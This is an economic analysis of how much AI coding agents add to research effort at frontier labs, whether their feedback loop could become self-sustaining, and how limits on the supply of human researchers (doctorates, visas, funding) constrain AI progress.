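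An advantage of measuring AI labour by spending is that more expensive models get more weight. An October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, had recently been doubling roughly every month. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) suggests somewhat slower growth for the typical researcher. Median use rose from $1,500 a day in September to $2,400 in October, a doubling time of about six weeks. Use at the 90th percentile reached $23,000 a day.

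Those two October figures imply an average of at least $3,260 a day, or about $800,000 over 250 working days. That is more than half of the average stock award at OpenAI in 2025, so agents are no longer a negligible research cost. But OpenAI probably pays much less than its list prices to run them. Part of the increase may also come from switching to a more expensive model. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) guesses that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

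Use cannot keep doubling every month for long. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year.

### What agents do to the estimate of r

Cunningham and colleagues left AI agents out when they calculated r, the return to research. Including them changes r less than a 100-fold increase suggests, because each input counts in proportion to its share of spending.

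Suppose agents' share of research spending rose steadily from 0.1 to 10 per cent over six months, while the amount of agent work grew 100-fold. Their contribution to the growth of research effort is their average share, about 2 per cent, times the natural logarithm of 100, which is 4.6. This comes to about 0.10. If the other inputs were tripling every year, they added 0.54 over the same six months. Total effort then grew by 0.64, compared with 0.55 without agents. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, r would fall from 1 to about 0.86.

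The correction is larger if agents account for more of the budget, but their share is still unknown. The efficiency estimate also has to cover the same months, but the threefold rate dates from 2024, when agents did little research.

### Why code is a poor measure of research

Anthropic's figures show that code output is only loosely tied to research progress. An earlier company publication, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reported that engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the filing counts the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. No one has reported a comparable jump in research progress.

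The filing's two figures are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 90 per cent of the code and each engineer's output rose 45-fold, the remaining 10 per cent would be 4.5 times everything an engineer contributed in 2024. People are unlikely to write that much more by hand now that they have agents, so "contributions" and "code" are probably different units.

When code takes almost no effort to write, researchers ask for tools, tests and charts that were not worth making before. Agents may also write long programs where short ones would do. A valuable discovery, meanwhile, can need very little code. The most valuable change in Gundlach and colleagues' component tests was normalising before each layer, which only requires moving a few lines.

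Counting experiments comes closer to measuring research, but it has a similar flaw. OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026, and noted that its available compute had also grown significantly.

### How much researchers think agents help

In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated roughly four times. Cunningham and colleagues report both results and consider the Anthropic figure very likely an overestimate. People making such estimates have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and they may count time saved on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

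OpenAI asked 101 research staff what share of their team's headcount they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and separately what share of their team's compute. The median answers were 40 per cent of headcount and 30 per cent of compute.

These answers give a rough estimate of how much agents add to research effort. If 60 per cent of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply the value of the team's labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, the two answers are consistent only when labour has an elasticity of about 0.41 and compute about 0.59. Agents then raise total research effort by a factor of (1/0.6)^0.41, or about 1.23.

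The 23 per cent gain is far smaller than the usage figures suggest. The estimate rests on the opinions of 101 people about a short period, and staff may have been reluctant to give up colleagues. Still, asking people what they would give up makes them compare agents with resources whose value they know.

### Whether agents can do the research itself

Agents' success depends heavily on the task. OpenAI estimates that the share of tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The table gives success rates for particular kinds of work, including two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

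| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The usefulness of a 46 per cent success rate depends on how long the results take to check. On three-hour tasks, an agent with this success rate saves an average of 83 minutes per attempt before checking, so a researcher gains more than an hour if checking takes ten minutes but loses time if it takes an hour and a half. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

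Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to estimate the longest tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. The estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks with a clear result, greatly exaggerate what agents can do in a real lab.

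He is probably right about the size of the gap, but it is less clear that the gap shows slow improvement. OpenAI warns that staff may change what they delegate as models get better. If researchers hand over harder tasks each month, the success rate can stay flat while the agents improve.

Two studies of complete research problems reached opposite results. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half their budget unspent.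 When their own automated reviews found faults, they added caveats instead of changing their approach.

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) turned 1,000 published AI papers into automatically scored tasks. The best agents beat the human authors' methods 74 per cent of the time.

The studies disagree largely because their tasks differed. Lu and colleagues chose papers whose main contribution was an improvement on some numerical measure, and their software often shrank the experiments to save compute, so the agents knew what to improve and could test as they went. No person checked the tasks or the results. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what would count as a good answer. But that study covered only two cases, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Together the studies suggest that agents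 are already good at improving a given measure and much worse at deciding what to pursue.

### Whether progress has sped up

If agents add a lot to research effort, progress should eventually accelerate. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI, although Naam writes that the company expects to reach that point soon.

METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. According to Naam, METR judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of this acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. Their explanation is plausible, since Anthropic's spending on compute grew 4.3-fold in a year. Outsiders cannot determine how much each factor contributed because, according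 to Naam, Anthropic had METR remove key evidence from its published report.

OpenAI's record shows less change. On its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate for the whole frontier is 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is small compared with the growth in agent use and may come partly from comparing two versions of the index. However, most of the growth in use is very recent, and research takes time to reach a finished model.

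### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Better models make research faster, and faster research makes better models. For this loop to accelerate AI progress without growth in outside inputs, the product of the three factors that Cunningham and colleagues identify must exceed 1:

r × e × c > 1

where e is the growth in research effort from one more ECI point, and c is the number of ECI points gained when the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1.

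They estimate c from the link between models' scores and training compute. Scores rise by about 6.5 points with each 2.7-fold increase in compute, an increase of 1 in its natural logarithm. Efficiency should have the same effect, since halving the compute needed is equivalent to doubling the compute available. Tripling efficiency in a year therefore adds 6.5 × 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), or about 7 points. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which adds another 9 or 10. The total of 16 to 18 points a year is a little above the rate Epoch AI measures, so 6.5 seems reasonable.

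If r is 1, e must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual value of e, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies at that time had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic staff are now four times as productive, e is ln(4)/16 = 0.087, which means each point raises productivity by about 9 per cent.

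A loop this weak still amplifies progress. Suppose a lab permanently adds 1 per cent to its research effort by hiring people and buying chips. With r at 1, its algorithmic efficiency is eventually 1 per cent higher than it would have been. The better models add 0.56 per cent to research effort, which eventually raises efficiency by another 0.56 per cent, and the next round adds 0.32. All the rounds together raise efficiency by 2.3 per cent, more than twice the effect of the original investment alone. But each round is smaller than the last, so progress would slow if outside inputs stopped growing.

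The next table shows how the result depends on r. The last two columns give r × e × c, which must exceed 1.

| Return to research, r | Research gain needed per ECI point | Strength of loop if AI makes research 4 times as productive | If AI makes it twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 8% | 1.13 | 0.56 |

With a fourfold gain, the loop becomes self-sustaining once r exceeds about 1.8. If effort triples, only the fastest published estimate of efficiency growth, tenfold a year, gives an r that high. These figures support the claim that self-sustaining acceleration has begun only if r and the productivity gain are both at the top of their ranges.

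The 9 per cent figure could also be too high because staff described their own tasks and because labour is only part of research effort. In the earlier calculations for Anthropic, labour made up 28 to 59 per cent of research spending. At those shares, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.5- to 2.3-fold, and e falls to between 2 and 5 per cent, which is below the threshold even if r is 2.

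But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the last eight points produced the whole fourfold gain in productivity, the recent value of e would be 17 per cent, above the threshold for an r of 1. Cunningham and colleagues think e is probably rising, so measuring it with each new model matters more than refining the average.

They also describe a way to estimate e from budgets, by multiplying agents' share of research spending by the value of one ECI point relative to running more agents. Research from 2023 implies that one point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more agents. If r is 1, agents would have to take up about half of all research spending to reach the threshold at 30 per cent, and no share would be enough at 15 per cent. The 15 to 30 per cent range comes from models that could barely act as agents, so it may be too low for current models.

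### Limits from compute and from human work

Agents speed up writing experiments more than running them. If labour and experimental compute are complements, compute soon becomes the bottleneck, just as it does for a lab that adds only researchers. Agents also use chips that could have run experiments.

An episode at OpenAI suggests that compute is already scarce. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons. In the reinforcement learning jobs it analysed, that work used 59 per cent less computing power in the following week. OpenAI says work on other models used about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so researchers apparently had other experiments waiting for chips.

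Tasks that only people can do also limit how much agents can speed up research. If these tasks take up a fifth of a project's time and agents make everything else four times as fast, the whole project goes 2.5 times as fast. Even if agents did the rest instantly, it would go only five times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

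Choosing what to work on may be one of them. High-level planning is a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write, and people had to step in on over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Staff told the company that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people, though one pre-training researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas.

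This limit may not be permanent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which the model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 per cent of cases in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. The test is Anthropic's own, and it measured choosing the next step in a project, which is easier than choosing the project.

Partial automation can also produce a burst of progress that fades. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and agents can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but further improvements cannot bring it below 50. The condition could therefore hold for a while and then fail.

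Large numbers of agents may also be hard to use. In the idea production function, doubling research effort multiplies the rate of progress by the same factor whether a lab has ten researchers or ten million. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that this is unrealistic because someone has to divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). If he is right, estimates of λ from fields with a few thousand researchers will overstate what millions of agents could add.

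## How long the human research workforce can keep growing

A lab can grow by hiring people who already do AI research, but the field grows only when more people enter it than leave. If the labs keep growing faster than the field, they will eventually run out of people to hire.

Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, after growing about 2.7-fold a year. If it kept growing at that rate, it would have about 740,000 employees in five years, more than the 519,000 people CSET counted in AI development jobs in the United States in March 2026.

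The number of NeurIPS authors grew far more slowly, by 39 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. At that rate there would be about 180,000 of them in 2031, a quarter of Anthropic's projected staff. The time it takes a lab to become as large as the pool it hires from is

t = ln(N/L) / (g_L − g_N)

where N is the size of the pool, L is the lab's staff, and g_N and g_L are their logarithmic growth rates. If there were about 33,000 NeurIPS authors by September 2026, Anthropic's total staff would outnumber them in less than three years.

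Many of Anthropic's employees do not do research, so it is fairer to count only those who do. A lab with 1,560 researchers, one of the earlier estimates for Anthropic, could double that number every year for about eight years before it matched the whole pool. The limit would come sooner in practice, because other labs and universities want the same people. If a group of labs already employed a tenth of the pool and doubled its research staff every year, it would exhaust the pool in a little over six years.

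### New doctorates

American universities awarded 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to the table *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The latest Taulbee Survey counts only 2,198 computing doctorates for 2025, although it also covers Canada. More than 90 per cent of graduates answer the government's survey, according to the National Academies, whereas many departments do not respond to Taulbee.

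Inside Higher Ed reported that 28 per cent of computing doctoral graduates in an earlier Taulbee Survey specialised in AI. The same share of 2024 graduates would be about 730 people, though the share has probably risen since. Anthropic added about 3,300 employees in the year to September 2026, more than the number of computing doctorates the country awards in a year.

In 63 departments that the Computing Research Association followed from 2020 to 2025, computer science doctorates rose from 897 to 1,351 a year, or by about 8.5 per cent annually. But the number of new doctoral students in those departments peaked at 1,714 in 2021 and fell to 1,446 by 2025, including a 15 per cent drop in the last year. The association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* predicts that this will reduce the number of graduates in the early 2030s.

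Half of computing doctoral graduates take more than 5.7 years from the start of their programme, so universities would have to expand years before employers needed the graduates. Over 5.7 years, a workforce growing 39 per cent a year becomes 6.5 times as large, and one that doubles every year becomes 52 times as large.

Universities have enough applicants, so a lack of supervisors is more likely to limit how many doctorates they award. International applications to the 63 departments rose by 88 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and domestic ones by 44 per cent. Across all responding departments, only about one application in eight led to an offer, though many people apply to several places. The median programme awards about 0.45 doctorates a year per tenured or tenure-track professor, so at that ratio one more graduate a year requires about two more professors. In 2025, the number of assistant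 professors in the departments that Taulbee follows over time fell by 6.6 per cent.

Comparable counts of computing doctorates are harder to find for China and Europe. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech and what the US is overlooking* cites official American data showing that China now awards more doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than any other country. About 40 per cent of Chinese university students study these subjects, roughly double the Western proportion, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The world supply of researchers could therefore keep growing while the American supply shrinks.

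### Students and people from other fields

Some researcher counts already include students, who make up nearly half of Digital Science's total for China. Adding each year's new PhDs to such a total would count them twice. A large number of students will increase the number of experienced researchers later, but only if they stay in research after they graduate.

AI also draws people from other subjects. Only 38 per cent of the 2024 computing graduates had a recorded bachelor's degree in the same broad field. According to NCSES figures, the share of new mathematics and statistics PhDs going into academia fell from 73 per cent in 2004 to 39 per cent in 2024, among those who had a job lined up other than a postdoctoral post. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of graduates with a definite job fell by six percentage points in both mathematics and the physical sciences, which may make more of them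 willing to switch to AI.

Software engineers can switch even faster, because they already have some of the skills and labs do not always require a doctorate. Hiring from other fields is probably how the labs have grown so much faster than doctoral programmes. But employers can hire the existing pool of suitable people from physics and software within a few years, and after that they depend on how many new ones those fields train.

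### Visas and research funding

The United States relies heavily on foreign students. Temporary visa holders earned 58 per cent of its computing doctorates in 2024. In the 2025 Taulbee data, about 70 per cent of new computer science doctoral students whose residency status was known came from abroad.

Jauregui-Volpe's *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering* reports that 73 per cent of graduates with temporary visas from 2017 to 2019 (32,650 of 44,450) still lived in the United States in 2023. If the same share of visa holders among the 2024 computing graduates stayed, along with all the other graduates, the country would gain about 2,200 researchers. If only half of the visa holders stayed, it would gain about 1,850, or 16 per cent fewer.

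Fewer foreign students are now arriving in the US. Between May and August 2025, the government issued 62 per cent fewer student visas to Indians and 34 per cent fewer to Chinese citizens than a year earlier, according to Mint's *US F-1 visas issued to Indian, Chinese students declined dramatically in 2025*. The figures cover students at all levels and come from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration.

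The number of people starting full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health fell less, by 9.9 per cent in 2025, according to NCSES's *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026). Total doctoral enrolment still rose slightly because it includes the larger groups admitted earlier. Most of the fall in new entrants was among foreign students, but fewer Americans started too, according to MATR's *As Universities Cut Back Research New Ph.D. Enrollment in the Sciences Dropped* (2026).

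Funding cuts affect both groups. Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* reports that many universities froze hiring or laid off staff because the Trump administration tried to withdraw billions of dollars in research grants in 2025. The federal government supports 40 per cent of American STEM doctoral students, and research described in Maryland Today's *UMD Among Top 5 Doctorate Producers in 5 Critical Tech Areas* suggests that more funding raises the number of PhDs roughly one-for-one. If every lost place means one fewer graduate, cutting a quarter of federally supported places would reduce the total number of graduates by 10 per cent.

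Visa restrictions limit the American workforce more than the global one. A student who can't get an American visa may train in China, Europe or Canada and publish methods that American labs can use. The global workforce loses a researcher only if that student can't find a comparable place elsewhere.

### AI-written dissertations

New PhDs may also be getting less practice in research than earlier ones, if AI does part of the work for them. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, studied about 226,000 people who earned STEM doctorates at US universities between 2019 and May 2026. They ran the Pangram AI-text detector on every dissertation abstract, and on a random sample of complete dissertations to check that AI writing in the abstract predicted AI writing in the full text. They then matched graduates to LinkedIn profiles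 to see what jobs they took.

No AI writing was found in dissertation abstracts from before 2023. The share of abstracts containing it was 1.7 per cent that year, 18.8 per cent in 2025 and 29.4 per cent in the first five months of 2026, according to the Chinese news site ScienceNet. The share was highest in mathematics and computer science, at 36 per cent. Pangram classified 90 per cent of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-written. Fewer than 5 per cent of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI.

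AI writing was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries and at lower-ranked programmes. Gross and colleagues therefore compared graduates of the same programme and year. Among those with first degrees from the United States, people with AI-written abstracts were 17 per cent less likely to go into academia and 16 per cent more likely to go into industry. The link between AI writing and academic jobs was weaker for people with foreign first degrees.

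Gross and colleagues argue that researchers often discover flaws in their logic while writing, so students who have AI write for them may learn less. Their study doesn't test this, because it doesn't measure what graduates can do. Gross suggests that students who already planned to work in industry may have used AI because employers there were unlikely to judge them on their dissertations. Weinberg (2026), in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*, also cautions that detection figures do not show how students used AI. A student who designed and ran every experiment could have asked a chatbot to write the abstract.

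Even a real loss of skill would only modestly slow the growth of research effort. If the 36 per cent of graduates in mathematics and computer science were each a fifth less productive, the whole group would contribute 7 per cent less, which is less than one year's growth in computer science doctorates since 2020. The loss could grow if AI use keeps spreading. Following the same graduates' research for several years would be a better test.

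### The limit in growth theory

In Charles Jones's growth theory, the number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a while, as a rising share of people go into research. That share cannot exceed 100 per cent. In the long run, research effort can therefore grow only as fast as the population of potential researchers. If that rate is n, the formula for steady progress becomes

g_A = r × n

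where g_A is the growth rate of the technology and r is the return to research.

Suppose r is 1, and research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year until growth in effort suddenly drops to 1.2-fold a year. Efficiency growth will gradually fall to 1.2-fold a year too, at a speed that depends on λ, the exponent on research effort.

| Year after the slowdown | Efficiency growth that year if λ is 1 | If λ is 0.5 |
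|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 2 | 1.7-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 5 | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 10 | 1.24-fold | 1.32-fold |
| Long run | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |

After ten years, efficiency would be 32 times as high if λ is 1, or 99 times as high if λ is 0.5. If it had kept tripling every year, it would be about 59,000 times as high.

The next table shows how long efficiency would take to triple in the long run if r were 1 and effort grew only as fast as each measure of the human workforce. The figure for growth in doctorates since 1958 comes from NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* (2026).

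| Effort grows as fast as | Annual growth | Time for efficiency to triple |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS authors, 2022–2025 | 39% | 3.4 years |
| Computer science doctorates in 63 departments, 2020–2025 | 8.5% | 13 years |
| All US doctorates since 1958 | 3.0% | 37 years |
| A population growing 1% a year | 1.0% | 110 years |

An r of 2 would halve these times, and an r of 0.5 would double them.

Population is still a distant limit. If one person in 1,000 could become an AI researcher, the world would have about 8 million candidates, and the number of NeurIPS authors could grow 39 per cent a year for another 17 years before reaching that total. Training places, research funding and what employers can afford will probably limit growth much sooner.

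### What could postpone the limit

Higher pay attracts people from other work. International Business Times UK reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had $23.7 billion in stock-award costs it had not yet recorded, or about $4.5 million for each of the 5,300 employees it had in September. But some of that money only raises the pay of people who would have worked in AI anyway. Anthropic's staff and other option holders also had $50 billion in options they could already exercise, so some of the company's most experienced researchers may be able to retire early.

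Wider recruitment, including from more countries, would help, but each new source of people gives only a one-off increase. Making the pool F times as large delays the limit by ln(F)/g years, where g is the logarithmic growth rate of demand for researchers. For example, women earned 26 per cent of US computing doctorates in 2024. If they had earned as many as men, the total would have been 48 per cent higher. That would cover nearly five years of growth at 8.5 per cent a year, but only about seven months for labs that double their staff every year.

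Compute can keep growing after staff growth slows. Suppose compute and researchers each have an elasticity of 0.5, compute grows fourfold a year and the number of researchers grows by 3 per cent a year. Research effort would still double every year. This holds only if compute can replace researchers fairly easily, and only while labs can afford that many more chips each year.

AI labour could remove the limit, because developers can add AI systems without waiting for people to be born and trained. Research effort could then grow faster than the human population indefinitely, as long as the supply of chips and energy kept up and no essential part of the work required people.

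### Weaker demand for junior researchers

AI labour could also shrink the supply of human researchers by replacing beginners. In The Conversation's *A PhD is an apprenticeship in research*, a computer security academic estimates that six weeks of work with AI tools produced what would have taken a PhD student at least a year. This is one person's guess about one project, but professors who have the same experience may take on fewer students. The academic warns against this because students learn to lead research by doing such work.

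Enrolment in US computer science programmes is already falling. Rembert (2026) reports in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* that it fell by 18.4 per cent at undergraduate level and 27.1 per cent at graduate level in the two years to autumn 2026, as companies cut entry-level coding jobs. Most of the graduate decline is probably in master's programmes. The Computing Research Association reports that, in departments that answered its Taulbee Survey in both 2024 and 2025, master's enrolment fell by 24.9 per cent and doctoral enrolment by only 2.2 per cent.

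AI is not the only cause, because the share of new PhDs with definite jobs was already falling across science and engineering in the year to June 2024, when AI agents could do little research.

The damage from hiring fewer beginners would take years to appear. Suppose a field has 10,000 experienced researchers, and each year 1,000 leave and 1,500 newly trained people join, so it grows by 5 per cent. If universities halve their intake, nothing changes until the students already in training graduate, about six years later. Then only 750 people join each year, and the field starts to shrink by 2.5 per cent a year. If employers discover then that they still need experienced people to direct the AI systems, training more will take another six years.
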